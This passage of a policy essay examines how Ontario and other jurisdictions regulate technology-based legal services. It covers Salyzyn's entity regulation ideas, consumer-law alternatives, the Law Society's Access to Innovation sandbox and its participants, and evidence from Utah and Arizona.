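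Salyzyn also analyses the "decision points" that regulators would face if they took this on. Under any scheme of this kind, a law society has to decide whether a lawyer who works alone should have the same duties as a national firm, and whether to prescribe particular policies or let each practice choose its own. It must also decide whether to inspect practices or rely on their own assessments.

Entity regulation goes further than encouragement, because it places duties on the organisation as well as on the individuals in it. A Canadian Bar Association committee supported it in *Entity Regulation*, arguing that a firm's culture heavily influences how its lawyers behave. The committee added that firms can often control behaviour more effectively than regulators can.

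The best-known evidence comes from New South Wales, Australia, which placed extensive duties on incorporated law practices. Complaints there fell by two-thirds, according to a Canadian Bar Association report described in a 2015 Canadian Lawyer article. The association called this "perhaps the most persuasive argument" for the approach. The drop is encouraging, but complaints are an imperfect measure of conduct. A firm that learns to settle grievances itself will generate fewer complaints to the regulator, even if its lawyers make as many mistakes as before.

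Salyzyn's article concerns law practices, so applying it to technology companies extends her argument. Some of the duties would transfer easily. A company can carry insurance, run a complaints procedure, secure its users' data and put a named person in charge of quality. Ontario's A2I pilot already requires approved providers to have insurance, complaints procedures and data protection, according to the National Law Review. These duties would address many of the concerns Salyzyn raises in her chapter, since a tenant who was given a bad answer would have somewhere to complain and some prospect of compensation.

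Other parts would not transfer. Ethical infrastructure supports lawyers who already owe duties to their clients and can lose their licences for breaking them. A technology company may employ nobody in that position, so a regulator would first have to decide what the company owes its users. A product error can also harm far more people than a careless paralegal could, because a wrong rule in a guided form affects every tenant who uses it until someone notices. Annual reviews of office policies would not catch an error introduced by a software update, so the regulator would need test results for the product itself, with new tests whenever the provider changed it.

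Another of Salyzyn's Slaw columns, *AI and Legal Ethics 3.0*, helps identify what such a regulator should examine. Developers give legal AI tools instructions that users generally cannot see. These can determine which precedents a tool favours, what follow-up questions it asks and how much detail it gives. Salyzyn was concerned about lawyers' independence from the few companies that build the models, and she called for transparency and consultation with legal experts. The column does not discuss tools for the public, but the same point applies to them. An instruction to keep answers short could remove the warning about the tenant's filing deadline, and she would have no way of knowing.

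She also raised the problem that many legal tools may depend on the same few AI models. A small provider can control its own instructions, legal content and complaints procedure, but not changes the AI company makes to the underlying model. Entity regulation would therefore work best for organisations that offer a defined legal service. It would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has many uses besides answering legal questions and whose developer may have no office in the province.

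### Other ways to protect users

Some writers would rather repair the unauthorized practice rules than replace them. Walters (2024), in *Re-Regulating UPL in an Age of AI*, cites earlier American research that identified confusion over what counts as unauthorized practice as a major obstacle to enforcement. Butler (2026), in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*, argues that courts should lead in defining it because they know what litigants need. A clear definition would at least let the charity with the guided form find out whether the rules prohibit it. It would help users less, because a broad definition would remove good tools along with bad ones, and a narrow one would leave the bad ones on the market.

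Consumer protection law is the main alternative. Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, would keep the practice rules for people who represent others in court or affect legal proceedings. She argues that extending those rules to software means regulating "the existence of tools rather than the risk of harm". Her article, like Butler's, appeared on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells AI products for legal work. Markovich has also led the Justice Technology Association, a trade group for companies that sell legal tools to the public and would gain from lighter entry rules. Her criticism of the practice rules is still sound, as the tenant's case illustrates.

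It is less clear that consumer law would protect the tenant. It is well suited to false advertising, such as a claim that a chatbot is as good as a lawyer, and it could also cover the dark patterns that Salyzyn describes. However, it depends largely on someone noticing the harm, and users often don't, as she argues in discussing credence goods. A refund would also be poor compensation for an eviction. Consumer law would probably need specific rules for legal tools, such as testing before release and compulsory insurance, which would make it much like the re-regulation she proposes.

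A regulator could also test whether a provider is fit to offer legal help, much as law societies check the character and competence of people who apply for a licence. It might require honest directors, enough money to compensate users, and staff trained to decide how the law applies to common situations. Such a test would keep out charlatans but do less to prevent honest mistakes, because a well-run company can still release a tool that misreads eviction notices. The regulator would therefore need to test products as well.

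Chris Bentley, a former attorney general of Ontario, opposed bringing technology businesses under the law society. Bentley (2021), in *The Regulatory Sandbox*, argued that extending the society's approach to entrepreneurs would set back the justice rights of Ontarians. The law society disagreed. Jacqueline Horvat, who chaired its Technology Task Force, said that inaction would risk letting providers "proliferate in Ontario outside of an effective regulatory scheme". This has largely happened with general chatbots, but it also lends some weight to Bentley's objection. If the law society supervises only the providers who come forward, a small developer of a tenants' form will have more obligations than the company whose chatbot gives the same tenant advice.

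## Regulatory sandboxes and Ontario's Access to Innovation project

Salyzyn was looking for ways to let law societies try out new kinds of service well before ChatGPT. Her June 2018 Slaw column, *See No Evil?*, discussed innovation waivers, which let one provider depart from a specific rule to try a new service. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, was granting these waivers. It promised to take no enforcement action against firms if an approved innovation put them in technical breach of its rules. Rocket Lawyer, an online legal services company, received a waiver to employ solicitors who could advise clients on complex files. Without it, the company could only have hired paralegals or referred those clients to independent lawyers.

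Salyzyn thought waivers might break a stalemate in Canada. Law societies there were afraid of change, and in debates about reform, one side tended to assume benefits and the other harms, with little evidence for either. These debates usually ended with a call for more study. With a waiver, a regulator could limit the risk and collect data from a real service.

The English regulator had broad criteria, such as whether a proposal was in the public interest and would protect consumers adequately. Salyzyn also worried that so much discretion would favour large, established firms over newcomers, and suggested publishing the decisions as a safeguard. She called waivers a small step and said it was too early to judge the English results. One reader proposed suspending the ban on sharing fees with non-lawyers for a few years, then abolishing it if nothing went wrong. Another suspected that large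 firms were using access to justice as a pretext for business structures that would mainly benefit themselves.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised pilot in which a regulator lets providers offer services that would, or might, break its current rules. The English waivers that Salyzyn found all concerned how businesses were organised, but a sandbox can go further and admit a software company with no licence. Financial regulators used sandboxes before legal regulators did.

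Utah opened North America's first legal sandbox in August 2020, and British Columbia followed later that year. By March 8, 2021, the BC law society had received over thirty applications, approved five and refused one, according to Slaw's *Regulatory Innovation With a Legal Tech Sandbox* (2021). The applicants' services included online wills, a virtual legal clinic and an AI program for legal research. Ontario's pilot came later, after three years of study by the Technology Task Force.

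### How A2I works

Anyone with an idea for delivering legal services through technology can apply to A2I, including lawyers and paralegals. The Law Society of Ontario's *How to apply* page and the Slaw column describe the process:

1. The applicant fills in a form about the proposed service, and the law society gives feedback and raises any concerns. Approval at this stage means only that the idea shows good potential.
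2. The law society examines the service in more depth, mainly to check its cybersecurity, privacy protection, insurance and procedure for complaints.
3. Once the developer has finished its own testing, the law society tries the final test version to confirm that it is "market ready".
4. The provider signs an agreement that covers data collection, complaints, insurance, reporting and audits. It can then serve the public for about two years, under supervision, without breaching the ban on unauthorized practice.
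5. A provider that has met its objectives may receive a permit to continue. The law society can also change its general rules instead of issuing individual permits.

Providers need three kinds of commercial insurance: general liability, cybersecurity, and errors and omissions, which covers professional mistakes. They must also advertise honestly and treat customers fairly in their terms of use. The law society designed the monitoring to protect consumers from four harms:

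- failing to use a legal right or remedy because of ignorance, error or poor-quality help
- buying legal services that are unnecessary or unsuitable
- having confidential data exposed or sold to others
- having no way to get redress when a provider does not deliver what it promised

The conditions of entry deal fairly directly with data protection and redress. Poor-quality help is much harder to detect, since users often don't notice it. Wills are an extreme case because the person who made a defective will has usually died by the time anyone finds the defect, which may be decades after the two years of supervision end. The law society would learn more by asking experienced estate lawyers to review a sample of finished wills than by counting complaints.

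### Who has taken part

The law society began accepting applications in November 2021 and approved its first participant a year later. This was Willful, an online service for making wills and powers of attorney, which received a two-year term "as it works towards a permit", according to the Law Society of Ontario's *Law Society's Access to Innovation project approves Willful as first participant* (2022). Doormat followed in June 2023 and LegalWills that December. By November 2025 the Law Society of Ontario's *Participating providers* page listed eight services:

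| Field | Providers | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Wills and estates | Willful, LegalWills, ClearEstate | Produce wills and powers of attorney from users' answers; ClearEstate also guides executors |
| Wills and estates | eState Planner | Helps lawyers and other advisers plan clients' estates |
| Real estate | Doormat | Closes property deals online, with its own lawyers providing the legal services |
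| Business | Incorporight | Sets up corporations and handles their annual filings |
| Business | Counselurdocs | Helps entrepreneurs draft shareholder agreements |
| Immigration | ImmInspect | Checks immigration applications for errors |

The Law Society of Ontario says one of A2I's aims is to make legal services more accessible, "especially in areas of high unmet legal need". Judging by this list, it has made little progress. None of the eight specialises in evictions, debt or family breakdown, and most serve people with property or a business. Commercial incentives probably explain much of this, since insurance and reporting cost money and these customers can pay.

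Philer is the only approved service that clearly uses generative AI. It helps home buyers with the legal side of a purchase, according to LegalTech Talk's *Philer AI Approved by Law Society of Ontario*. Ankita Sharma founded it in 2022 as a product for real estate lawyers. The law society had approved it by November 2024 but left it off the list of eight a year later, so either the list was incomplete or Philer had left. One service for home buyers is little evidence of how well AI would advise a tenant or a separating parent.

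The public evidence on A2I's results is poor. The Law Society of Ontario's *News and reports* page for the project lists only one progress report to Convocation, from June 2022, when the pilot had no participants. Neither that page nor the list of providers has figures for applications, users, complaints or permits. Approved providers have to report to the law society, so it should have at least some of this information.

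Saskatchewan's law society has been more open about a similar experiment, a four-year pilot of limited licences for people who aren't lawyers. Davidson (2026) reports in *Law Society of Saskatchewan annual report details limited licensing, public complaints portal* that the pilot approved 38 licences and served 9,165 clients. The province then amended its legislation, and the law society issued the first licences under the permanent scheme in January 2026. People used the pilot service, but the number of clients doesn't measure whether they got good help.

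Many estate lawyers who regularly attend the Ontario Bar Association's lunch meetings on trusts and estates raised concerns about Willful's approval and asked what the association would do, according to the association's *Brown Bag Lunch February 21 2023* (2023). The association replied that it had taken part in discussions about A2I's design and administration but not in reviewing applications. These lawyers compete with Willful, which is a reason to treat their objections cautiously. But they also see what happens when a will fails, so the law society would benefit from their evidence.

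### Evidence from Utah and Arizona

In March 2023 Salyzyn reviewed two works on sandboxes for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent research. She noted that she sat on A2I's Advisory Council and was giving only her personal views. One, *Legal Innovation After Reform* (2022) by Engstrom, Ricca and two colleagues at Stanford Law School, examined 57 organisations that Utah and Arizona had authorised by June 30, 2022. The researchers also interviewed providers in both states and in England and Wales.

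The two states had relaxed different rules. American lawyers generally may not share fees with non-lawyers or let them own part of a law firm. Arizona permanently removed those restrictions for businesses it approves, but kept its ban on unauthorized practice. Utah's sandbox could waive the ownership rule, the ban on unauthorized practice or both. Utah continued to oversee the businesses it approved, and had authorised the sandbox for only seven years.

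Engstrom and colleagues found that, of the two states, only Utah was producing new services that used technology or non-lawyers to deliver legal help. It was also the only one seeing innovation among non-profit and community organisations, or new ways of serving people on low and middle incomes. The researchers drew conclusions cautiously because the reforms were new and the two legal markets differ. Both states had also begun licensing other legal professionals, who might have been meeting some of the same needs.

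The rules themselves partly explain this result. Arizona still required a lawyer to provide the legal services, so its reform could hardly have produced software that provides them without one. The comparison supports relaxing the ban on unauthorized practice if a regulator wants that kind of service. It does not show that a temporary sandbox works better than a permanent change, because no state in the study had permanently relaxed the ban as Utah did temporarily.

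Salyzyn paid particular attention to who took part. Traditional law firms made up 35% of the organisations, and another 35% were "law companies" that generally used the reforms to bring lawyers into their services. She presumed that lawyers' involvement benefited the public by bringing some quality control. But she asked whether reforms could be as innovative as possible without a wider range of participants, and whether regulators should do more to make others feel welcome.

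The study's figures cannot be used to answer her question, because they include Arizona, where the rules guaranteed that lawyers would be involved. Ontario's experience suggests a different concern, which is that admitting technology companies did not by itself produce much variety in the problems they addressed. Most of the eight services on A2I's list do not appear to be law firms, yet half deal with wills and estates.

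Salyzyn's review covers who entered the market and whom they served, but not how often clients complained or were harmed. Ontario most needs those complaint and harm figures before it makes any permission permanent. Stanford researchers published a five-year update in 2025, and the Law Society of Ontario put it first in the course materials for its April 2026 technology conference, *Technology and Legal Practice 2026*, under the heading "The Future of Legal Service Regulation in a ChatGPT World".

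The other work in Salyzyn's review, *The Legal Innovation Sandbox* by Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, deals with sandbox design, including how regulators choose participants, reduce risks and monitor services. Ford and Ashkenazy also describe the sandbox run by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which gives each participant a case officer who helps it follow the rules and checks that it has the right safeguards. A case officer could be especially useful to small developers, who said in Salyzyn's privacy project that they often did not know where to start.

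Ford and Ashkenazy warn that lawyers "are trained to aim for perfection" and may try to design a perfect sandbox before opening it. They recommend improving it during the pilot instead. Ontario approved Willful more than four years after setting up its task force, and two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and generative AI began to change the market.

### Bentley's objection

Chris Bentley objected to the pilot within two weeks of its approval. He thought the law society assumed that unlicensed help was dangerous without comparing it with the danger of having no help. He also thought the law society lacked the expertise to judge technology companies, and that five years was far too long for a pilot when technology changes every few months.

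Bentley argued that the law society prosecutes few providers but investigates them when lawyers complain. He wrote that some new companies had folded under investigation because they were too small to fight, not because they had done anything wrong. He named none of these companies, so the claim is hard to check. He expected A2I to make such investigations more routine, and asked whether companies it turned down would have to close.

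A bencher raised a similar objection, saying that the best way to kill innovation is to regulate it. The Slaw columnist replied that the existing rules already prohibited technology companies from providing legal services, so a sandbox had to be better than the status quo. That is legally correct, but it does not fully answer Bentley, who was describing what happens in practice. A company that already operates without permission and has little fear of prosecution takes on new obligations by joining A2I and gains little freedom.

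A2I offers more to cautious developers, particularly lawyers who could lose their licences. The Law Society of Ontario says it hopes removing this risk will encourage lawyers to build tools for the public as well as for other firms. Removing the risk also addresses Bentley's complaint that the plan did nothing for lawyers who wanted to innovate.

Approval also has some commercial value. Doormat advertised its acceptance as a "stamp of approval", and LegalWills (2023) presented its own as proof of its dedication to protecting clients. CBA National reported that Jordan Furlong, a legal market analyst, had predicted that the sandbox would reassure investors.

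Bentley's doubts about A2I's appeal look reasonable, given how few providers have joined. The low number does not prove that regulation deterred others, because slow approvals or a shortage of suitable applicants would also keep it low. His stronger claim, that A2I would reduce innovation overall, would need evidence of services that developers abandoned or never started because of it.

### Lawyers as judges of their competitors

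The Slaw columnist supported the pilot but saw a potential conflict of interest in letting elected lawyers and paralegals decide who may compete with them. In the 2015 bencher election, many successful candidates had campaigned against letting non-lawyers own law firms, and the new Convocation rejected the idea. The columnist feared a future campaign against "robot lawyers" in which candidates would ignore the sandbox's results. Even benchers who act in good faith may believe too readily that the public needs a lawyer.

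Utah's Supreme Court created a separate Office of Legal Services Innovation, whose staff include specialists in economics and data analysis. Ford and Ashkenazy also favour some independence for whoever runs a sandbox, because legal regulators may have a vested interest in existing services. Ontario gave its program some independence by setting up an Advisory Council that can draw on outside experts, but Convocation still controls the program and its future.

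There are practical arguments for leaving the law society in charge. Its mandate already covers all legal services in the province, and a new regulator would need legislation. The columnist added that nobody else had offered a well-developed plan. Reports in 1990 and 2000 recommended a separate regulator for paralegals, but the province never created one, partly because people feared two regulators would confuse the public and apply different standards.

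The approvals so far do not look like simple protectionism, since the law society has admitted several companies that compete with small law firms for ordinary work such as wills and house purchases. Bias could still affect which applications fail or how long they take. Publishing anonymous summaries of refusals, with reasons, would help outsiders check for bias. Salyzyn proposed something similar for waivers in 2018.

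### After the pilot

In 2021 the law society said only that successful participants "may" receive permission to continue operating. The Slaw columnist preferred Utah's approach, under which providers could stay in business after the sandbox unless the data showed their services caused harm. The columnist worried that Ontario's vagueness would send entrepreneurs to other industries, since the law society could shut down a safe and viable service by declining to issue a permit.

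Five years later, providers still do not know what conditions they will have to meet to keep operating after their two years of supervision. When Convocation extended A2I in November 2026, it told its futures committee to draft a policy that would let participants continue, according to So. Willful, Doormat and LegalWills had already passed the two-year mark. The law society describes the initial term as renewable, which could explain how they kept operating. The decision makes it more likely that good providers will be able to stay. The committee is expected to produce a workplan in spring 2027.

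It also has to consider the many providers that never applied. The Law Society of Ontario states that direct-to-consumer legal technology services "are breaking the rules" in the province, though some may not realise it. This claim is sweeping, given the legal uncertainty about guided forms and chatbots. If the law society is right, the few companies in A2I bear costs that their competitors avoid.

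More enforcement would give providers a reason to apply to A2I, but it could also shut down useful free tools whose makers cannot afford to meet the conditions. Lighter requirements for low-risk services would reduce that problem. Neither step would do much about general chatbots, because A2I assesses particular legal services before their release.
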